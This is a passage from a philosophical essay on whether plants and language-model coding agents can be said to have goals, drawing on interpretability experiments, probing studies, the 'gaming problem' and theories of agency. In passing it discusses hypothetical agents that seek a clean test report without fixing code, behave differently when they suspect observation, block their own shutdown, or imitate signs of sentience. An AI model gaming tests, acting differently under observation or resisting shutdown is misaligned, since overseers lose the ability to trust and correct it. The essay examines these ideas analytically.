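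The worry about text is less serious for the coding agent, whose text edits files and runs programs. Stalnaker's account also suggests a test for the agent. Researchers could edit its activations so that it treated a missing library as installed, changing nothing else. If it wants the tests to pass, it should try to use the library and then change its approach when the error appears. The researchers could then restore the accurate belief and edit the candidate goal. The poetry experiment changed only the target, and a model that controls every word in its task has little to be mistaken about.

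David Chalmers has proposed a much more ambitious programme, *propositional interpretability*, which aims to explain a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a test has failed or wanting it to pass. Ideally, researchers would have a "thought log" that recorded all the relevant attitudes as they arose. The programmer could then look up whether the agent was trying to repair the program or only to get a clean report.

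A log of a model's attitudes would need more information than the features in the poetry experiment provide. A feature for "rabbit" stands for a word or an animal. To record an attitude, researchers would need to identify a proposition, such as that the line will end with "rabbit", and establish whether the model is predicting it or aiming at it. They would also have to decide which attitudes to leave out, because anything that believes four tests failed arguably believes that more than three did, and that more than two did.

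Asking the model for its thoughts would not produce a reliable log. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But their trace showed that one set of features had estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and that the model had combined the results.

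### Goals without a goal state

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a log would generally have anything to record. Their first reason is that very different internal processes can give systems the same goal. Two mice that both seek cheese may have quite different processes in their brains, and a single mouse may have several that lead it to seek cheese. A probe trained to recognise the goal in one system may therefore fail in another.

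Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from a different distribution in each task. They then trained two probes, one simple and one more flexible, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither probe did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly.

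The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks require different behaviour, the weights must contain the difference, and anyone could find it by running the network on points from each task. The probe's failure shows only that it couldn't extract that information. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this when they say that the type of probe may be responsible. The probe also examined weights, while most research on language models examines activations. And a network that sorts points in a single step isn't pursuing a goal in the sense that the coding agent might be.

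Because mechanisms can differ between models, researchers cannot assume that a state they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a counterpart in another model, and Ma and Rui's results suggest that it often doesn't. But this doesn't prevent them from identifying a goal in a single model. Researchers found the "green" feature in one poem and it worked in many others, so it was reasonably general within that model.

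Rajcic and Søgaard's second reason is that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Someone who examined its brain would find a search for yellow things, and would have to know about the mouse's surroundings to say that it was seeking cheese. An astronaut might likewise be heading for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus.

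This limits what mechanistic evidence can establish, but the goal may still be knowable. An experimenter can test whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things by offering it yellow wax. If the mouse goes for the wax as eagerly as for the cheese, its internal state was a better guide to its goal than the observer's description. A coding agent whose activations represented only "no errors in the report" would raise the same question, and an experimenter could test it by giving the agent a way to get a report that was clean for the wrong reason.

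Their last reason comes from neuroscience. El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice that had learned a series of tasks had brain activity that tracked their *progress* towards a goal, in a form that applied across tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that an animal can reach a goal without representing it, so researchers looking for a represented outcome may not find one. This is a bigger problem for representationalists than the failed probe. The coding agent might likewise track only whether the last change had helped. Representationalists could count such a state as part of having a goal, but they would have to stop requiring that some state represent the final outcome.

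### Checking the labels

After researchers find a state that influences behaviour, they still have to decide what it represents. Friedman and Duede point out that the answer can depend on which concepts the researchers use. Their example is the Othello network, where results differ greatly depending on whether researchers classify the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe for truth might instead have found what experts widely believe.

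In one example from the poetry experiment, the model with the "rabbit" feature added followed a line about falling rain with "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues count this as a success, but it is one only if the feature stands for a kind of animal rather than the word "rabbit". The difference matters because only the word could have been chosen for its rhyme with "grab it".

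Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should therefore start from behaviour in many situations. They would vary a model's training and instructions, the user's requests, the available tools and the earlier conversation, and only then look for the mechanisms responsible. They take the idea from a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. One of its examples is a fish that senses its surroundings through a weak electric field. Scientists had applied signals to the whole fish and carefully mapped how it avoids interference from its neighbours. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce a much more local signal. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

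This seems circular. Researchers looked inside models because the same behaviour could have several explanations, and now they need behaviour to interpret what they found inside. If they knew that a state meant "rabbit" only because the model went on to write "rabbit", then saying that the model wrote "rabbit" because of that state would explain nothing.

This circularity is harmless when the behaviour used to label a feature differs from the behaviour the label explains. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by looking at the texts in which they were active, and fixed the labels before measuring the effects of their interventions. The label "green" could have turned out to be wrong, because the labelling did not guarantee that adding the feature at a line break would produce a line ending in "green". Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they rose when things felt hotter,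 and later used them to show that a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer stays at nearly the same temperature.

Friedman and Duede's argument therefore supports combining the two kinds of evidence more than it supports putting behaviour first. With the rhyme, looking inside the model came first and was more useful. A reader of the couplet could not have known when the model chose "rabbit", and a complete stored list like Block's could have produced the same lines without any state that redirected them.

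This circularity is a bigger problem when the label claims more. It is easy to recognise when a model ends a line with "green", but "wants the tests to pass" is a claim about what the agent would do in a great many situations, so one successful intervention supports it only slightly. If researchers could check the label only in tests that the agent recognised as tests, they might also be measuring how it behaves when it suspects it is being observed.

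### What researchers can and cannot read

Goldstein and Levinstein contrast the limited behavioural evidence about language models with "perfect internal access" (quoted in Friedman and Duede). Researchers can record and change every number in a network, while no neuroscientist has comparable access to a brain. But researchers understand only a small part of what the numbers do.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it revealed only a fraction of the mechanism. They chose their published examples from these successes. Their second network reproduces the original imperfectly, and they cannot interpret what it leaves out. Their method also takes as given how the model moves information from one position in the text to another. It can therefore show that the word "like"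 depended on the plan at the line break, but not why the model drew on information from the line break at that point.

Lindsey and colleagues think the field is still looking for the right concepts for describing what happens inside a model, and they hope the limits of their methods will guide later research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team has since turned to more practical aims, moving towards tasks with measurable results that bear on safety problems in today's models.

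Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An answer such as "the model wants the tests to pass" would still need the same checks as any other label, especially because a similar tool sometimes invented details when automated auditors used it on Marks and colleagues' model. A negative result would be even harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the poems without visible plans were improvised or whether their method had missed the plans. If researchers searched the coding agent for a state representing a successful test report and found none, the agent might have no such state, or it might have one that current tools cannot detect.

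## Where the comparison between plants and language models breaks down

A pea plant and a coding agent have little in common, except that both behave as if they were trying to achieve something and it is hard to find out whether anything inside them represents what that is. This invites a parity argument, which holds that similar cases deserve the same verdict:

1. Some plants reach the same outcome by different means when conditions change, as *Potentilla* does when it competes for light.
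2. That is enough to attribute goals to those plants.
3. Language-model agents also reach the same outcome by different means when conditions change.
4. So it is enough to attribute goals to language-model agents.

In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles makes a similar argument about cognition, defining a system as cognitive if it senses, interprets, responds flexibly, anticipates and learns. Hayles finds all five abilities in plants, and also in language models by counting the intake of text as a kind of sensing.

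Someone who is sure that language models have no goals, however flexibly they behave, can use the parity argument to conclude that flexible behaviour isn't enough to show that plants have goals either. One of Hayles's examples gives some support to this conclusion. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed the brains of several frogs and put acid on their bellies. A frog would try to wipe the acid off with one leg, and if Pflüger cut off that leg, it would use the other. Hayles calls this an automatic response with no flexibility. But the frog found another means to the same outcome when conditions changed, so it was flexible by the parity argument's standard. Either a frog without a brain had the goal of removing the acid, or this kind of flexibility isn't enough to show that something has a goal.

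Colaço (2023) notes in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans* that if a plant meets a theory's criteria for cognition, a sceptic may treat this as a reason to reject the theory.

Both versions of the argument treat plants and models alike, but in *What Counts As A Mind?* Lawrence, who works with the MINT Lab, distinguishes between them. Lawrence thinks that climbing beans anticipate events and make decisions, whereas chatbots trained on human data only simulate human thinking.

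On the cybernetic account, this difference in treatment would be a mistake. If behaving persistently and flexibly is all there is to having a goal, it doesn't matter where the behaviour came from. But if the behaviour is only evidence of a goal, the parity argument also has to assume that it is equally good evidence in both cases. Its strength depends on how likely the behaviour would be without the goal:

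odds after seeing the behaviour = odds before × (chance of the behaviour with the goal / chance of the behaviour without it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain goal, and that a system with the goal would show a certain behaviour 90% of the time. If a system without the goal would show the behaviour 10% of the time, observing it raises the probability of the goal to 90%. If a system without the goal would show it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same behaviour could be strong evidence of a goal in one system and weak evidence in another.

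Anyone who treats plants and language models differently needs a reason besides wanting a different verdict, just as the heuristic in *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* requires an independent reason for treating similar explanations differently. Some definitions of intelligence separate the two without giving such a reason. According to *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Anthony Trewavas defined plant intelligence as adaptive variation in growth and development during an individual's lifetime. A language model fails to meet this definition simply because it doesn't grow. But *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* defines intelligence as flexible, adaptive problem solving when more than one response is available, which describes the coding agent well.

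### Learning from people who have goals

In 2022, Google's chatbot LaMDA wrote to the engineer Blake Lemoine that it had a deep fear of being turned off. In an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that such a statement would be evidence of feeling if a person made it, but not when it comes from a system trained on vast amounts of human writing, which shows how people describe their fears and which descriptions others believe. In what they call the *gaming problem*, a system without feelings can use human data to imitate the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

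Andrews and Birch imagine a model that refuses to write an advertisement for a soldering iron because it would rather convince the user that it is sentient. They point out that their essay would soon be in the training data of other models, which could then reproduce the refusal. If a later model refused in this way, that would not prove it had a goal of its own.

Their subject is sentience, but the argument applies to goals too. The human writing that models are trained on is full of people who meet an obstacle and try something else. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call what models do "purpose-structured", meaning that it has the form of purposeful action because the people who wrote the training text had purposes. Plants have had no such training. Some orchids evolved to resemble female wasps because the resemblance attracts males, but peas did not evolve to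 look purposeful to botanists.

This difference affects only the evidence from behaviour. Training on human writing makes it more likely that a model without a goal would behave as if it had one, but it doesn't prevent a model from having a goal. It may even give a model a goal. Children have goals, even though they also learn from other people what wanting something looks like.

Andrews and Birch hold that a sign loses its value as evidence once a system can game it. That seems right about statements but too strong about actions. One of their examples is a robot that makes pained faces when a trainee doctor presses on it. The robot needs only a simple rule to convert pressure into an expression. No rule that simple would repair a program that nobody had seen before. Still, the coding agent has probably learned from many records of programmers at work, so its persistence on an ordinary task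 is weaker evidence of a goal than similar persistence in an animal.

One response is to use tests that don't rely on what a model says about itself. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a study by Birch and others based on an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of different voltages and noted which shocks made them abandon their shells. A trade-off like this is harder to imitate than a complaint. But people also write about trade-offs, so a model could learn to imitate those too, and Andrews and Birch warn that gaming can affect behaviour other than speech.

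Another response is to look inside the model. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked models whether they were conscious and used classifiers trained on their activations to judge whether they treated their own answers as true. Researchers could use the same method to test the statement "I want the tests to pass". But a model playing an assistant might treat the statement as true only of that character.

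The gaming problem doesn't affect every artificial system. The simulated agent that crossed MacDermott and colleagues' grid was never trained on text, so it could not have been imitating descriptions of people trying to reach a destination. In this respect it was more like a plant than a language model.

The absence of gaming doesn't make a plant's behaviour good evidence of goals either. Andrews and Birch argue that when octopuses and crabs show a long and varied list of signs of sentience, the best explanation is that they are sentient, because they can't have copied the signs from us. This reasoning is less convincing for goals in plants, because evolution may have produced each sign through a simple local rule. So even a plant without goals is quite likely to behave as if it had them.

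The parity argument may therefore be roughly right, if flexible behaviour is equally weak evidence of goals in plants and models. But the rival explanations differ, so researchers need different experiments to rule them out. They should test a plant in conditions where following an evolved rule would lead it away from what it needs, such as misleading shade for *Potentilla*, and a model in conditions where doing what people usually do would fail.

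### Staying alive

A plant has to keep itself alive. According to organisational theories, living things have goals because they continually produce and maintain themselves, which makes some conditions good for them and others bad. Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for being an agent in this sense. A system must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, its goals or standards must arise from this process, and it must be the source of its own behaviour. Someone blown towards a bicycle by the wind does not meet the third condition, because the wind causes the movement.

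The model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps this process going, and poison is bad because it stops the process. The bacterium changes how it swims to get more sugar. A plant seems to meet the same conditions, since it builds its own tissues, dies without light and changes its growth to reach more light.

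Barandiaran and Almendros think language models fall short on all three, because people build and maintain them, nothing bad happens to them if they answer wrongly, and their training objective comes from outside. They add that a model never notices its own mistakes unless a prompt points them out. That is less true of the coding agent, which runs the tests and changes its approach when they fail. Barandiaran and Almendros do accept that running a model in a loop brings it closer to being the source of its behaviour.

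Unlike gaming, self-maintenance affects whether a system can have goals at all. If the organisational theory is right, no amount of flexible behaviour could show that the coding agent has a goal. Even a model that blocks its own shutdown would not have one, because preserving a process that others built is different from producing it. But Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can comfortably count as agents if agency consists in reasoning with representations of the world, as other theories hold.

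One objection to tying goals to survival is that people pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, and a hunger striker pursues one that threatens it. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that a person also maintains an identity made up of habits and projects. They use themselves as an example: they struggle to write their paper well because they see themselves as philosophers. This is a good answer, but it weakens the case against machines. If maintaining a network of habits can give rise to goals, a coding agent that revised its notes after each task, and so changed how it approached the next one, would be doing something similar on a small scale.

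Suppose the coding agent had to pay for its own server with money it earned by repairing programs. Its existence would then depend on passing the tests. But if its weights, instructions and commands stayed the same, it is hard to believe that having to pay would give it a goal it previously lacked. An organisational theorist could reply that paying for a server is different from making one's own parts. In that case, being at risk is not enough to give an agent goals, and the theorist has to explain why an agent must make its own parts before it can try to repair a program.

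Hayles defends machines differently, by arguing that they count as part of life. Hayles's reasons are that people supply what a model needs, as one partner in a symbiosis supplies the other, and that models belong to a lineage that evolution started. This doesn't answer the objection, because people also look after libraries and recopy old books, and the books have no goals.

Self-maintenance may not be sufficient for having a goal, either. It explains why catching insects is good for a flytrap, but the trap would also shut on a pencil, so the benefit doesn't show that anything in the plant aims at catching insects. Some scientists use "goal-directed" more loosely. *Plant emotion revisited* reports that even critics of plant consciousness regard goal-directed behaviour as an evolved trait of all organisms. That usage may be reasonable in biology, but it leaves open whether plants have goals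 in the representationalist's sense.

### One body and many copies

A pea plant is a single body that grows in one place, while the same language model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, playing a different character in each. A goal must belong to something, so this difference affects what can have goals as well as the evidence for them. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is when it comes to language models, since the candidates include the text being processed, the network that processes it and the hardware underneath.

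Plants are less unified than they look. Lee describes a plant as a network of partly independent roots and shoots with no central organ, and compares it to a swarm. *Potentilla reptans* spreads by runners that put down roots and can become separate plants. If one runner grows towards light while another grows more leaf area, it isn't obvious whether the plant is pursuing one goal in two ways or each runner is responding to its own surroundings.

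Copies can each have a goal. When a bacterium divides, both resulting bacteria can swim towards sugar, and an agent's separate runs could likewise each have the goal of passing their own tests. But copying makes the evidence harder to combine. If an experimenter tests one plant ten times, the plant keeps any lasting change from the earlier trials, as the *Mimosa* plants did when they stayed habituated for weeks. Ten fresh runs of a model are more like single tests of ten identical seedlings, so they don't show whether any one run would keep a goal over time.

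Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model with Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They use the comparison to show how much a model depends on outside aids, but Leonard also has a goal, and he spends the whole film pursuing the man he believes killed his wife. That goal is fragile, because anyone who alters a note can redirect him. The comparison still fails in an important respect, because his wish for revenge outlasts any particular note. Researchers could test whether the coding agent's goal also outlasts its record by deleting the record halfway through a task and leaving the half-repaired program in place. If the agent then had no idea what to do, its goal had depended on the record.

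### What researchers can see

Biologists don't know the mechanism behind much of what plants do, but where they do know it, as with the flytrap's charge, they can usually explain it in a few sentences. By contrast, researchers can record everything a language model computes but interpret little of it.

Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to read a 1,750-token essay and write a 250-token summary. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 500 million years to finish.

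This difference affects only the evidence. A system can have a goal that nobody can read, and a simple mechanism doesn't automatically rule one out. The difference is also smaller than it seems. A list of every molecule in a pea would be as useless as a list of every activation in a network, and Barandiaran and Almendros note that even a single bacterium is too complex for anyone to follow in full. Biologists can explain the flytrap because they have found a description with a few parts that each do a recognisable job. Researchers are looking for such descriptions of language models and have found some, such as the state behind a planned rhyme.

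Models are also much easier to experiment on than plants. A researcher can copy an agent in the middle of a task, change one internal state in one of the copies, and run both from there. Nobody can return a pea plant to an earlier state and let it grow again. This advantage may outweigh the difficulty of reading a model's activations when testing whether a state helps to cause behaviour.

### Bacteria and slime moulds

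Other organisms without brains can help show which of these differences are unique to plants. A slime mould is a single-celled organism that can spread out as a network in search of food.

| | Plant | Bacterium | Slime mould | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human descriptions of goals | No | No | No | Yes |
| Builds and maintains its own body | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can become several individuals | Often, from cuttings | Yes, by dividing | Yes, when cut up | Yes, by copying |
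| Known mechanism | In part | Well understood for swimming towards food | In part | Fully recorded, mostly uninterpreted |

These differences also apply when language models are compared with other organisms. Self-maintenance separates language models from living things in general. Training on human descriptions separates them from plants and microbes, but not from people, who also learn from what others say about their goals. Plants differ from other organisms in that they mostly act by growing. Lawrence points out that a plant that grows the wrong way can't quickly reverse it. A bacterium can change course within seconds, so an experimenter can observe far more corrections from it in an afternoon than from a bean plant in a week.

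Bacteria also raise a problem for one of Hayles's criteria. Hayles describes an experiment in which researchers gave *E. coli* two sugars, first lactose and then maltose. After several generations, the bacteria switched on their genes for using maltose as soon as they detected lactose. When maltose stopped following, the response disappeared over further generations. Hayles accepts that this is a genetic adaptation by the population and falls short of fully cognitive behaviour. But a language model's training also happens before anyone uses it, and its weights then stay fixed. If a population's history doesn't count as learning by the individual bacterium, it is unclear why the model's training should count as learning by the agent carrying out a task. A better example of learning would be what the agent finds out during the task, such as which software library is missing.

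Even learning by an individual doesn't show that it has a goal. Lawrence describes a gel containing gold particles, made by researchers in Finland. The gel melts when heated but at first doesn't melt in light. After exposure to heat and light together, it melts in light alone. The gel isn't alive, so it isn't maintaining itself, and it has never read anything that would let it game the test. If the MINT Lab eventually shows that peas can learn by association, the peas will have passed a test that a gel can also pass, at least in a simple form.

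### Using humans as the yardstick

The comparison does support the conclusion that a plant or a model could have a goal without the mechanism that produces goals in people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) identify two ways of judging models unfairly by human standards in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*.

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something unrelated to the ability caused the failure. For example, they can ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

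Researchers have made the same mistake with animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes experiments in which a dog watched someone hide a reward in a container, move the container behind a screen and leave the reward there. Dogs often failed to find the reward, which suggested that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later research found that the container had distracted them. Markel's peas, which barely responded to light, may be a similar case in plants.

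The other unfairness, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss an ability because the system achieves it differently from a person. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way taught in school, but it is still adding if its method works for numbers in general. They contrast such a method with a table of memorised sums, which would fail on a new sum. That test wouldn't distinguish Block's complete list from a general method, because the list already covers every case.

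Plants face a similar bias in favour of animals. Aristotle held that plants neither perceive nor move themselves, and defenders of plant cognition think this division still shapes what people count as cognition. *From "Plant Blindness" to the "Plant Revolution"* (2025) criticises leading textbooks on comparative cognition for not mentioning non-animal species at all. A definition of cognition that required moving from place to place would exclude plants before anyone ran an experiment. This would be the same mistake as defining gas exchange by gills or lungs, which would overlook that leaves do it too.

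One could object that human standards are appropriate for language models, because people are the only undisputed case of thinking in language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking but not a requirement for other systems. They are right, but their reply leaves open how different a process can be and still count as the same ability. For goals, an interpretationist can allow more variety in the process than a representationalist can.

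Avoiding anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a system too readily, also shouldn't lead us into the opposite bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called *anthropodenial*, which is refusing to see traits that are there. Judging systems by human standards can cause both errors. Lawrence, in *New studies suggest consciousness exists in organisms without brains*, argues that tests modelled on human minds lead us to credit AI with too much and slime moulds with too little. Chatbots do well on such tests because they learned from the people who designed them, while slime moulds can hardly be tested this way.

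The simplest goal-directed system Okasha describes compares a represented end point with its present condition, which doesn't require neurons. A plant might make this comparison using chemical signals spread across its roots and shoots, and a coding agent might make it partly in the notes it writes between attempts. A researcher who expected to find a goal in one place, like an intention in a person's head, could miss it in both the plant and the agent.
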